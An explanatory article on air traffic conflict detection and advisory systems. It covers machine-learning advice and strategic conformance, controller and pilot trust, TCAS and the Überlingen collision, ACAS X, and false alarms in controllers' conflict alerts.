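# Machine-learning advice on air traffic conflicts: conformance, transparency and human trust

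## Air traffic conflicts, advisory systems and the measures of trust

Advisory systems for air traffic conflicts warn a controller or pilot that two aircraft are going to come too close to each other, and some also propose a manoeuvre to prevent it. Engineers used to write all the rules for these programs by hand. Researchers now also train them by machine learning, which gives designers a choice. A program can copy how one particular controller solves conflicts, copy the common habits of a group, or ignore both and compute the solution that scores best on a measure such as extra distance flown. The choice matters because the controller remains responsible for the traffic and must decide, under time pressure, whether to follow the program's advice.

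### What a controller does

En-route controllers handle aircraft between the areas around airports, mostly while they are cruising. A small team manages each block of airspace, called a sector. In the United States, under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Team Position Responsibilities*, a radar controller talks to the pilots and uses radar to keep aircraft apart, while a radar associate plans ahead and coordinates with other sectors. The division of duties is flexible, and the whole team is responsible for the sector. European centres have a similar pair, the tactical controller and the planning controller.

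The separation minimum is the least distance allowed between two aircraft. The FAA's *Radar Separation* sets it at 5 nautical miles (nm) horizontally for most en-route traffic, and permits 3 nm up to about 23,000 feet where radar coverage is good enough and several other conditions hold. Vertically, the FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Either kind of spacing is enough alone, so one aircraft may legally pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

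A conflict is a predicted loss of the separation minimum. If nobody acts on it, the two aircraft usually pass closer than the rules allow but do not collide. Controllers and engineers call the work of finding and removing conflicts "conflict detection and resolution". The aviation-safety article *Conflict Detection* describes detection as arguably the most complex part of a controller's work and resolution as relatively straightforward. To resolve a conflict, the controller changes an aircraft's level, heading or speed and then checks that the pilot complies. A conflict can have more than one solution, as simple geometry shows.

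### A worked conflict

Take two aircraft at the same altitude. Write r for the position of the second relative to the first, and v for its velocity relative to the first. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the distance between them after a time t is |r + vt|. That distance is smallest at

t = −(r·v)/(v·v)

distance = |r + vt|

The dot product r·v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart. If t is positive, their distance apart at time t is the closest point of approach (CPA), and a CPA below 5 nm is a conflict unless the aircraft are far enough apart vertically.

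Suppose aircraft A is at (0, 0) flying east, and aircraft B is 40 nm east and 40 nm south of it, at (40, −40), flying north. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nm a minute. Then r = (40, −40). A's velocity is (8, 0) and B's is (0, 8), so v = (−8, 8). Then r·v = −640 and v·v = 128, so t = 5 minutes. After five minutes r + vt = (0, 0), so the two aircraft would meet.

If the controller turns A to the right, A passes behind B. Because the speeds are equal, turning A by some angle rotates the relative velocity by half that angle. The new CPA is therefore the distance between the aircraft at the moment of the turn (56.6 nm at the start) times the sine of half the turn. The table gives the new CPA for three sizes of turn and three moments of turning, assuming that A changes heading instantly.

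| Right turn by A | CPA, turning 5 minutes before the meeting | CPA, turning 3 minutes before | CPA, turning 2 minutes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 4.9 nm | 3.0 nm | 2.0 nm |
| 15 degrees | 7.4 nm | 4.4 nm | 3.0 nm |
| 20 degrees | 9.8 nm | 5.9 nm | 3.9 nm |

With five minutes left, a 10-degree turn is slightly too small, while 15 and 20 degrees are both legal. One controller will prefer 15 because A's detour is shorter. Another will prefer 20 because pilots take time to respond and the wind may differ from the forecast. A left turn of 15 degrees also yields 7.4 nm, but A then crosses in front of B. The controller could also turn B instead, or move either aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet. The separation rules don't determine which of these options to choose, so two competent controllers can have recognisably different styles. One component of style is the target CPA, the distance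 the controller aims for.

### How far ahead each aid predicts

The table also shows why the timing of a warning matters. A three-minute delay turns a gentle correction into one of more than 25 degrees. But earlier predictions are less accurate. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) pointed out that any forecast of an aircraft's position depends on a guess about its future behaviour, which becomes less reliable further into the future. Designers have responded with several aids for different time horizons.

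The conflict probe has the longest look-ahead time, typically about 20 minutes. It projects the paths of all the aircraft in an area and checks them against each other. The American version, described in the FAA's *Decision Support Tools*, combines flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks. Its trial-planning function lets controllers test a change of route or height before they issue it. The FAA forbids controllers to use the predicted positions in place of the radar picture. According to the FAA glossary entry reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, the probe displays a red alert for a predicted separation of 5 nm or less and a yellow one from 5 to about 12 nm. The 15-degree and 20-degree solutions above are both legal, but they would still show yellow on those thresholds because the aircraft would pass close enough to deserve watching.

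A probe can also reduce unnecessary manoeuvres. The National Research Council described a field evaluation at Indianapolis in which four teams of three controllers used an earlier American probe after 16 hours of training. With the probe, they gave fewer manoeuvre instructions, and no aircraft lost separation. Without it, controllers had been turning aircraft as a precaution in cases where the probe's longer and more accurate predictions showed that no manoeuvre was needed.

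European designs give the two controllers on a team tools with different look-ahead times. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), from the European Union's air traffic research programme, specified a tool for the planning controller that detects encounters 20 to 30 minutes ahead and one for the tactical controller that works 5 to 10 minutes ahead.

Short-term conflict alert gives at most about two minutes' warning, and by then none of the turns in the table is large enough. The controller also has to notice the alert, decide on an instruction, speak it and hear the pilot read it back before the aircraft begins to turn. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for air navigation safety, therefore classes the alert in its *Guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert* as a safety net to catch what the controller has missed. Managers must ignore it when they calculate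 how much traffic a sector can take. A decision support tool, by contrast, may change how controllers work and may let them handle more aircraft. The cockpit collision-avoidance system TCAS also works on a horizon of minutes or less, but its advice goes to the pilots.

All of these aids can stop at a warning, whereas a resolution advisory proposes a specific manoeuvre, such as "turn A right 15 degrees". In the 1990s NASA and the FAA developed the Center TRACON Automation System, a set of tools for arriving traffic. One part of it looked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and offered solutions. It tried changes of speed and altitude first, and offered a turn only if neither would work. That order was a design choice, and a controller who likes to solve conflicts by turning aircraft would have chosen a different one. The National Research Council saw a real possibility that controllers would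 at first mistrust the system's advice if it differed much from their usual practice. It also cited evidence that their confidence grew once they had used the advice on live traffic and could see the flow improve, by 13 percent. Controllers can therefore come to trust unfamiliar advice, at least where they can see its benefit on the screen.

### What machine learning adds

The CPA formula determines whether a turn is legal, but it does not rank the legal turns. In a rule-based program, engineers supply the ranking. Machine learning offers two other ways to produce one.

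In supervised learning, developers collect records of past conflicts and what a controller did about each, then adjust a model until its output matches the recorded choices. Given a new conflict, the model produces the manoeuvre that the controller would probably have chosen. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* presents this as an alternative to pre-defined control strategies, which do not always fit how an individual operator decides.

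Reinforcement learning works by trial and error in a simulator. The program tries manoeuvres, receives a score for each outcome, and gradually shifts towards the choices that score well. It needs no examples from people, but a designer must decide how to score the outcomes.

An imitator needs enough examples, and it reproduces whatever is in them, including habits that have no good reason behind them. An optimiser improves only what its score measures. If the score penalised only detours and losses of separation, a perfect optimiser would turn A in the example above by a little over 10 degrees, giving a CPA of 5 nm with hardly any margin. This would break no rule, but many controllers would find it uncomfortable.

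### Conformance and transparency

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, described strategic conformance as the fit between human and machine strategies. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022), which reports a later experiment with 34 controllers, describes it as an apparent match. The word "apparent" matters because conformance concerns the solution that the controller sees. A program may arrive at "right 15 degrees" by a calculation that no human would perform and still conform perfectly.

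Personal advice conforms to the habits of the controller who receives it, and group advice conforms to what a set of controllers tend to do. Optimised advice follows a computed objective instead, although it may match what a controller would have done anyway.

Air traffic engineers also use "conformance" in an older, unrelated sense. An aircraft conforms if it keeps to the route, height and speed that the controller has cleared it for, and conformance monitoring software raises an alert when it strays. From here on, "conformance" always means strategic conformance.

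Transparency is how much a system shows of its goals and the reasons for them. An arrow showing only the new heading provides very little. A solution space diagram provides more because it marks, around an aircraft, a forbidden zone of headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. A controller can see that the advised heading lies outside this zone, and by how much. A line of text stating the target closest point of approach (CPA) also shows the purpose of the advised heading.

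Westin and colleagues expected transparency to help most when the advice differs from what the controller would have done, because matching advice needs little explaining. They also noted a drawback to conformance as an ideal, since decision aids that improve on present practice will sometimes have to propose solutions that controllers would not have thought of. A perfectly conforming aid might be pleasant to work with and save time, but its solutions would be no better than the controller's own.

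### Acceptance, agreement, trust and reliance

Researchers measure a person's response to advice in several ways, and the results need not move together.

Acceptance means that the controller carries out the advisory, as given or slightly changed. Westin and colleagues graded how closely controllers followed the advice. Given "turn A right 15 degrees", a controller could accept it, increase the turn to 20 degrees, change it to a left turn, replace it with a climb or, in the second of their two simulations, reject it outright. Here, the first two responses count as acceptance. Agreement is a rating of how far the controller agrees with the advisory, which Westin and colleagues measured from 0 to 100.

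In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can interfere at each step. An operator may trust a tool and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or may judge that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also influence behaviour. For this reason, Lee and See objected to treating reliance as a measure of trust, and researchers usually ask about trust in questionnaires.

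Suppose a controller has seen a program give two bad advisories in the past week, and it now advises turning aircraft A right by 15 degrees. The controller works out the geometry independently, arrives at the same turn, and accepts the advisory in full. The agreement rating might be 95, yet the controller trusts the program no more than before and would have caught a third mistake. Conversely, a controller who fully trusts the program may reject its advice because there is a thunderstorm to the right of A and the program has no weather data.

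Compliance means doing what an alert or advisory says. Reliance is broader and means using a system's output, or its lack of alerts, in place of one's own check. The controller in the example complied without relying. Another controller, who stops scanning the radar for crossing traffic because the probe shows no alerts, is relying on the probe even though there is nothing to comply with. Over-reliance is reliance or compliance that continues when the system is wrong. An experiment in which the program is never wrong therefore cannot detect over-reliance, however readily people take the advice.

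In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used an older set of terms that overlaps with this one. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people who work with it. Lee and See gave examples of misuse and disuse from outside air traffic control. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

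More trust is therefore not always better. Lee and See recommended calibration, a match between how far people trust a system and what it can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. EUROCONTROL's guidelines similarly treat mistrust and complacency as equally undesirable, and the training they require should teach controllers when the short-term alert works well and, "more importantly", when it does not, for instance after a sudden manoeuvre.

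### Consent and exception

The harm that over-reliance can do depends partly on whether the system needs a person's approval to act. Under management by consent, the system proposes a manoeuvre, and nothing happens until a person approves it. Under management by exception, the system carries out its plan unless a person stops it. If the controller is distracted, the conflict stays unresolved under consent, whereas under exception the manoeuvre goes ahead unexamined.

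Most of the conflict advice in the research literature takes effect only if the controller accepts it. One function in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's project was instead meant to find encounters early and resolve them without the controller's active involvement, by assigning aircraft a time over a point on their route. By the end of the project, it had reached only technology readiness level 3, while the tactical controller's en-route tool had reached level 6.

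The National Research Council recommended that, for tasks with much uncertainty and risk, automation of decisions should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. It also wanted the controller to carry out that action by hand or by voice, arguing that this encourages a person to review the system's recommendation. A controller who has to speak the instruction to a pilot probably thinks about it more than one who approves it with a keystroke, which makes the consent more meaningful. The simulations by Westin and colleagues had no radio, and controllers accepted an advisory by clicking a button marked "EXECUTE".

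## The cockpit collision-avoidance system TCAS

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, is a last safeguard against mid-air collisions and works without help from the ground. At least 25,000 aircraft carry the current type, TCAS II, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). It issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, spoken in the cockpit as "Traffic, traffic", prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. A resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", requires them to act at once. Unlike controllers, who may decline the advice of a conflict probe, pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, but radar recordings show that they often fail to follow it.

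### From a radio reply to an advisory

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that also answer air traffic radar. The delay before each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude. TCAS works out the closing speed from successive replies and divides the distance by it to estimate the time left until the closest point of approach. The American scientist John Morrel proposed using time in this way in 1956. An alert at a fixed distance would leave a crew much less time to avoid a fast military jet than a light aircraft.

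Simple division has a weakness. Two aircraft that converge very slowly can get dangerously close while the estimated time is still long. The TCAS formula therefore includes a correction:

time = (r − D²/r) / closing speed

Here r is the current distance between the aircraft and D is a safety distance, which for resolution advisories rises from 0.2 nm near the ground to 1.1 nm at cruising altitudes. When r shrinks to D, the time becomes zero, however slowly the aircraft are closing.

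Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when this time falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls below 35. Near the ground the thresholds drop to 25 and 15 seconds, and below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no resolution advisories. For either advisory, the two aircraft must also be close in altitude or about to be.

Suppose the controller in the earlier worked conflict does nothing, and aircraft A and B are both level at 35,000 feet, closing at 679 knots. TCAS issues a traffic advisory when they are 9.2 nm apart, about 49 seconds before they would meet, and a resolution advisory at 6.8 nm, with 36 seconds left. By then it is far too late to keep them 5 nm apart by turning. TCAS gives only vertical advice, because its estimate of the other aircraft's bearing is too rough for advising turns. It aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude, which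 is less than the controller's 1,000 feet.

To select a manoeuvre, TCAS first calculates what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap, avoiding a path through the other aircraft's altitude where it can. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives the required gap. Both calculations assume a standard pilot who reacts within five seconds and changes vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. In the example, such a pilot would gain about 730 feet by the time the aircraft met, and the required gap at that altitude is 600 feet. A pilot who took ten seconds longer to react would gain only about 490 feet. TCAS repeats the calculation every second, and it can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory if the first one is not working.

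### Why the advice cannot follow a pilot's habits

If A and B both climbed at the same rate, they would still collide, so their TCAS units have to select opposite directions. The first unit to identify a threat selects a direction and sends the other a message over a data link, such as "do not pass above". The second unit can then select only downward manoeuvres. Occasionally, both units select the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identifying number, reverses its advisory. EUROCONTROL considers the usual term "coordination" misleading because the units do not negotiate. Each only sends the other its selected direction.

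This arrangement prevents TCAS from tailoring the direction of its advice to each pilot. If the pilots of A and B both habitually prefer to climb, at most one can have that preference met, and nothing on board A contains information about the habits of B's pilot. Each unit sets the strength of the manoeuvre separately, so a designer could in principle offer a cautious pilot a steeper climb. But a climb that is too steep can create a new conflict with a third aircraft, and one that is too shallow can trigger stronger advisories on one or both aircraft.

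A system meant to learn a pilot's habits would also have very little data to learn from. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, found 1,256 initial resolution advisories in radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. That is about one every 7,200 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years.

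### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona came into conflict with a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were over southern Germany, in airspace controlled by the Swiss company Skyguide. Both aircraft had TCAS II, version 7.0.

TCAS advised the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The controller did not know about either advisory and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Its pilots obeyed the controller, while the Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided near the town of Überlingen at 21:35:32 UTC, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

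Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reported that the investigators blamed both the controller, who was working alone, and the Tupolev's pilots. Skyguide received the widest criticism. It accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators also found that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, were ambiguous about how pilots should respond to an advisory. National regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. Two crews in the same airspace could therefore disagree about which instruction took priority, although the system was safe only if both gave priority to the same one.

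An earlier conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS advice nearly caused a collision near Yaizu, Japan, in January 2001. A Boeing 747 crew followed the controller's instruction to descend although TCAS was advising a climb, and the approaching DC-10 also descended, as its own advisory required. Violent last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people.

The rules are now explicit. IATA, the airlines' trade association, instructs crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. ICAO (2022) reminded its members that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, especially when both aircraft have coordinated equipment. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. This works only if the pilot reports promptly, because until then the controller may be as unaware of the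 advisory as the Skyguide controller was. Some countries now send the advisory automatically to the controller's display, although ICAO has published no procedures for using this information.

Version 7.0 of the TCAS software could reverse an advisory, but not when two aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as at Überlingen. Investigators counted eight more such events in European airspace over the next five years. Version 7.1 detects this situation and, if only one crew is complying, reverses that crew's advisory, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before closest approach. Europe has required version 7.1 on all larger civil aircraft since December 2015, but the United States still allows older versions.

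Version 7.1 of TCAS also uses the aircraft's actual motion in its calculations, instead of expected compliance, when the vertical speed shows that its own pilot is not following the advisory. The other crew's advisory changes to match. This adapts the advice to the individual pilot only in a limited way, because it takes account of the present manoeuvre but not of personal habits.

### How often pilots comply

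Michalski and Drozdowski used radar recordings of twelve months of traffic in the busy core of European airspace. They measured compliance with the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since a pilot may have no time to respond to a shorter one. They used two definitions of compliance. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a published threshold at a fixed moment, such as eight seconds after the advisory. Method B also allows for a five-second reaction and a realistic acceleration, and gives credit to a pilot who is moving towards the required speed but has not yet reached it.

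An aircraft in level flight that receives an advisory to descend needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, after a reaction time of five seconds, so even a textbook response is not quite complete at eight seconds. *What's going on up there?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots had followed only 38 percent of advisories at that point. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, drew attention to another result from the same study, that 34 percent of responses went in the opposite direction. Some of those crews had probably not had time to reverse an existing climb or descent. The results were much better at twelve seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

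Under Method B, which is fairer to the pilots, 55 percent of responses were correct at eight seconds and 54 percent at twelve. The rest were too weak, absent, excessive or opposite to the advisory. EUROCONTROL still gave these figures in 2025. IATA planned to add measures based on Method B to its data service for airlines in 2025. Radar evidence is limited because the tracking software updates only every four seconds and the exact moment of an advisory is uncertain. But timing alone can't explain such a large shortfall, and correct responses did produce larger vertical gaps. Airline crews generally complied better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft.

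Radar cannot show why a pilot deviated. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they had not followed 15 percent of advisories. The main reason, given in 45 percent of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Ignoring an advisory for this reason is risky because the aircraft in view may not be the one that caused it, and its crew may be about to manoeuvre on an advisory of their own. The survey's 15 percent is far below the radar figure, probably in part because pilots who respond late or weakly remember having followed the advice.

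EUROCONTROL lists other causes: pilots misread the display, misunderstand the spoken message, put the controller's instruction first or trust their own judgement. Lack of practice probably contributes. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered the rarer and more demanding advisories, such as those to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time.

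Bad wording caused some of the errors. Version 7.0 used the message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell a crew to climb or descend more slowly. In French airspace alone, researchers identified 15 cases in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 uses "Level off, level off" instead. Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than necessary, but pilots already know how to do it. The designers gave up some efficiency to make the advice easier to follow, and they made the same change for all pilots.

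Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, compared several ways to improve compliance. Their pilots complied for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic execution raised the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

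Some Airbus aircraft can already fly the advisory automatically if the autopilot is on, while the pilot monitors. This changes management by consent into management by exception. In September 2021, 31 percent of the A320 family and 33 percent of A330s were flying with this function enabled. The function removes slow reactions as a cause of non-compliance, but a pilot who disagrees with the advisory can still take over.

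### When pilot and alert use different criteria

A pilot may have good reason to think an advisory is unnecessary. In Europe, more than two-thirds of resolution advisories are issued while the aircraft still meet the separation minimum. Most occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. For example, one aircraft may be climbing and another descending to adjacent levels, 1,000 feet apart, as the controller instructed. The pilots know that they are about to level off, but TCAS has no access to the altitude set in the autopilot, so it projects the climb and descent onwards until the two paths cross. Controllers have similar trouble with their own alerts.

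In the 1990s, Amy Pritchett and John Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied disagreements of this kind in a flight simulator. Their pilots flew closely spaced parallel approaches, in which two aircraft descend side by side towards neighbouring runways, and did not always follow the alerts about the other aircraft. Pritchett and Hansman attributed this to the pilots judging danger by different criteria from those built into the alerting system. If they were right, a pilot may ignore an alert without being careless or distrusting the equipment in general. The mismatch resembles a lack of strategic conformance, but it concerns whether to act rather than which manoeuvre to choose.

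TCAS is an example of how such criteria can differ. EUROCONTROL describes crews on parallel approaches who received resolution advisories while about 1 nm apart horizontally and 600 feet vertically. TCAS estimates how soon two aircraft could meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. When they are going to pass at a distance, their closing speed falls towards zero as they draw level, so the estimate rises even though they are still getting nearer. If one then turned suddenly towards the other, an alert based on that estimate could come too late. The designers therefore stop the estimate from rising once the aircraft are close. This is a sensible precaution, but because it allows for a sudden turn, pilots can get an advisory even when both aircraft are exactly where they should be and they can see the other keeping to its own approach path.

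Even so, EUROCONTROL wants pilots to follow every advisory. A crew has five seconds to respond, and only later analysis of the recorded data can establish whether the advisory was needed. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to the pilot, but unnecessary advisories are still harmful because they may teach crews to ignore later ones.

### ACAS X: a table in place of rules

The FAA has funded a successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, since 2009. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules and thresholds by hand. For ACAS X, they specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out the best action for every situation in advance and stores the results in a table.

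The method is called dynamic programming. A state s describes the situation: the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the advisory now in force. For each state, the computer finds the action a with the lowest expected cost:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest cost obtainable from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ a moment later. The computer can start at the closest point of approach, where the outcome is known, and work backwards.

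In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 100. If the risk of collision is 2 percent without an advisory and 0.5 percent with one, the expected penalty is 200 without the advisory and 50 + 100 = 150 with it, so the advisory is better. If the risks are 1 percent and 0.3 percent, the expected penalties are 100 and 130, so the table entry is "no advisory". Raising the penalty for an advisory makes the system issue fewer of them, which raises the collision risk.

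In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, allowing for sensor errors, and looks up the penalty for each possible action in the table. It adds a few penalties that depend on current conditions, such as height above the ground, and selects the action with the lowest total. The same inputs always give the same advice, and the onboard system does not learn from the pilot.

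Neural networks have played a minor role. Researchers have trained them to approximate the large tables of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, using much less memory. Because the approximation is inexact, engineers then need to show that the network never gives dangerous advice where it differs from the table.

The designers of ACAS X considered whether pilots would accept its advice. They measured acceptability partly by how often the system reverses an advisory, sends an aircraft through the other's altitude or disrupts a flight when the danger is low. The score used to optimise the advice therefore accounts for pilots' common objections, but not for an individual pilot's preferences. Pilots are expected to respond to an advisory in the same way as with TCAS.

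The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, performs better than TCAS in simulation. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* puts the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20 percent. In a European validation over 12 million simulated flight hours, ACAS Xa issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 from TCAS. The safety benefit was between 16 and 24 percent if both pilots complied and about 47 percent if one of them did not. The second figure may be more relevant, given how often real crews fail to comply.

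TCAS still did better than ACAS Xa in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa gave an advisory in only 85 percent of very close encounters, against 97 percent for TCAS, although the missing advisories all involved very slow convergence and the simulations showed no loss of safety. Of ten top-priority European criteria for acceptability, ACAS Xa met seven at least in part and fell at least partly outside the limits on two, while the tenth showed no significant difference. These tests used models and recorded traffic, so they cannot establish whether pilots will comply more readily with a system that interrupts them less.

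Another variant, ACAS Xo, addresses the problem of parallel approaches. The pilot can select one nearby aircraft and either suppress alerts about it or apply modified logic to it, while keeping full protection against all others. This lets the crew supply information that TCAS lacks, namely that the selected aircraft is meant to be nearby.

ICAO accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 in November 2022, and the European Union approved both ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo in March 2025. In April 2025, however, some components still needed certification, there were no European operating rules for ACAS Xo, and EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. ACAS Xu, which has had a technical standard since December 2020, did not yet have European approval.

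## False alarms from controllers' conflict alerts

Controllers also get warnings they do not need. Strictly, a false alarm is an alert about two aircraft that would have kept the separation minimum even if nobody had acted. Better software can reduce false alarms but not eliminate them, because real conflicts are rare among the many encounters the software checks.

### Why rare conflicts make false alarms common

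Suppose a program examines 1,000 encounters, of which 10 are real conflicts. It detects 99 percent of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 990 harmless encounters. On average, it gives 9.9 true alerts and 9.9 false ones, so half of its alerts are false even though it classifies 99 percent of encounters correctly.

In general,

share of alerts that are true = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of encounters that are conflicts, h the proportion of conflicts that the program catches, and f the proportion of harmless encounters that it flags. If only one encounter in 1,000 is a conflict, the same program's alerts are true just 9 percent of the time. To make 90 percent of alerts true when one encounter in 100 is a conflict, its designers would have to cut f from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent.

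### Moving the threshold

Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the program gives an alert, but the program then misses more conflicts. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 encounters would lead to a CPA of 4 nm, which makes them conflicts. Another 90 would lead to a CPA of 7 nm, and the aircraft in the rest are too far apart to matter. The program's CPA predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 nm.

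| Program gives an alert if predicted CPA is below | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 6 nm | 9.1 | 0.9 | 23 |
| 7 nm | 9.8 | 0.2 | 45 |

Each step adds fewer caught conflicts and more false alarms than the one before. Only better prediction can catch more conflicts while giving fewer false alarms. With a standard deviation of 1 nm and a threshold of 6 nm, the program would catch 9.8 conflicts and give 14 false alarms.

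Choosing the look-ahead time involves a similar trade-off. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions. One will turn away in 12 seconds, but the program gives an alert because it has no access to that aircraft's flight plan. Waiting would prevent this false alarm but would delay some true alerts too long, because the controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond. A missed conflict can kill people, while a false alarm usually takes only a moment's attention, so designers let the program give alerts on fairly weak evidence and accept many false alarms.

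### The search for a cry-wolf effect

That choice makes sense only if controllers keep responding to the alerts. People who have had many false alarms may respond late to a true one or ignore it, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. The FAA had reason to worry about this because the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, had examined 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers either failed to notice a conflict or low-altitude alert or did not act properly on it. At one facility, somebody had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude alerts with paper and masking tape.

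Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used recordings of real traffic to test whether false alarms make controllers less responsive. They studied the aircraft tracks surrounding 495 conflict alerts at US en-route centres, classified each alert as true or false, and checked whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's path. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres. If false alarms had this effect, controllers at the centres with the most false alarms should also have been the most likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late.

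Controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, and responses were no slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, by Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), gives slightly different totals, 497 alerts at five facilities with 47 percent false, and reports that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithms needed no substantial change.

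The researchers were more concerned about conflicts whose geometry was hard to visualise, because controllers relied on the alert more in these cases but complied with it less. An alert ought to be most useful for such conflicts, so the researchers suggested modifying the system to deal with them.

The study is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect, but it could not have detected a small one. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. If controllers ignored one true alert in 1,000, a sample of 270 would probably contain no such case, but a national system would still produce some. The comparison between centres also has few data points, and centres differ in traffic and working habits as well as in false alarms.

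Allendoerfer and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion from similar recordings. They matched alerts to radio and telephone conversations and found no recorded controller response to 62 percent of 231 en-route conflict alerts. Many of these alerts needed no response. Just over half of the aircraft involved in en-route conflict alerts had a special status, such as military flights in reserved airspace. When controllers at en-route and terminal facilities did respond, they did so before the alert for 67 percent of the aircraft. When the first response was an instruction to a pilot after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds, so controllers evidently did not see most alerts as urgent.

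From these figures, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that up to 87 percent of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. That is roughly the 62 percent that got no response plus the two-thirds of the rest where the controller had already acted. The estimate is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the team picked the sectors and hours with the most alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper by the same researchers, uses a narrower definition and puts the nuisance rate at 62 percent en route and 44 percent around airports.

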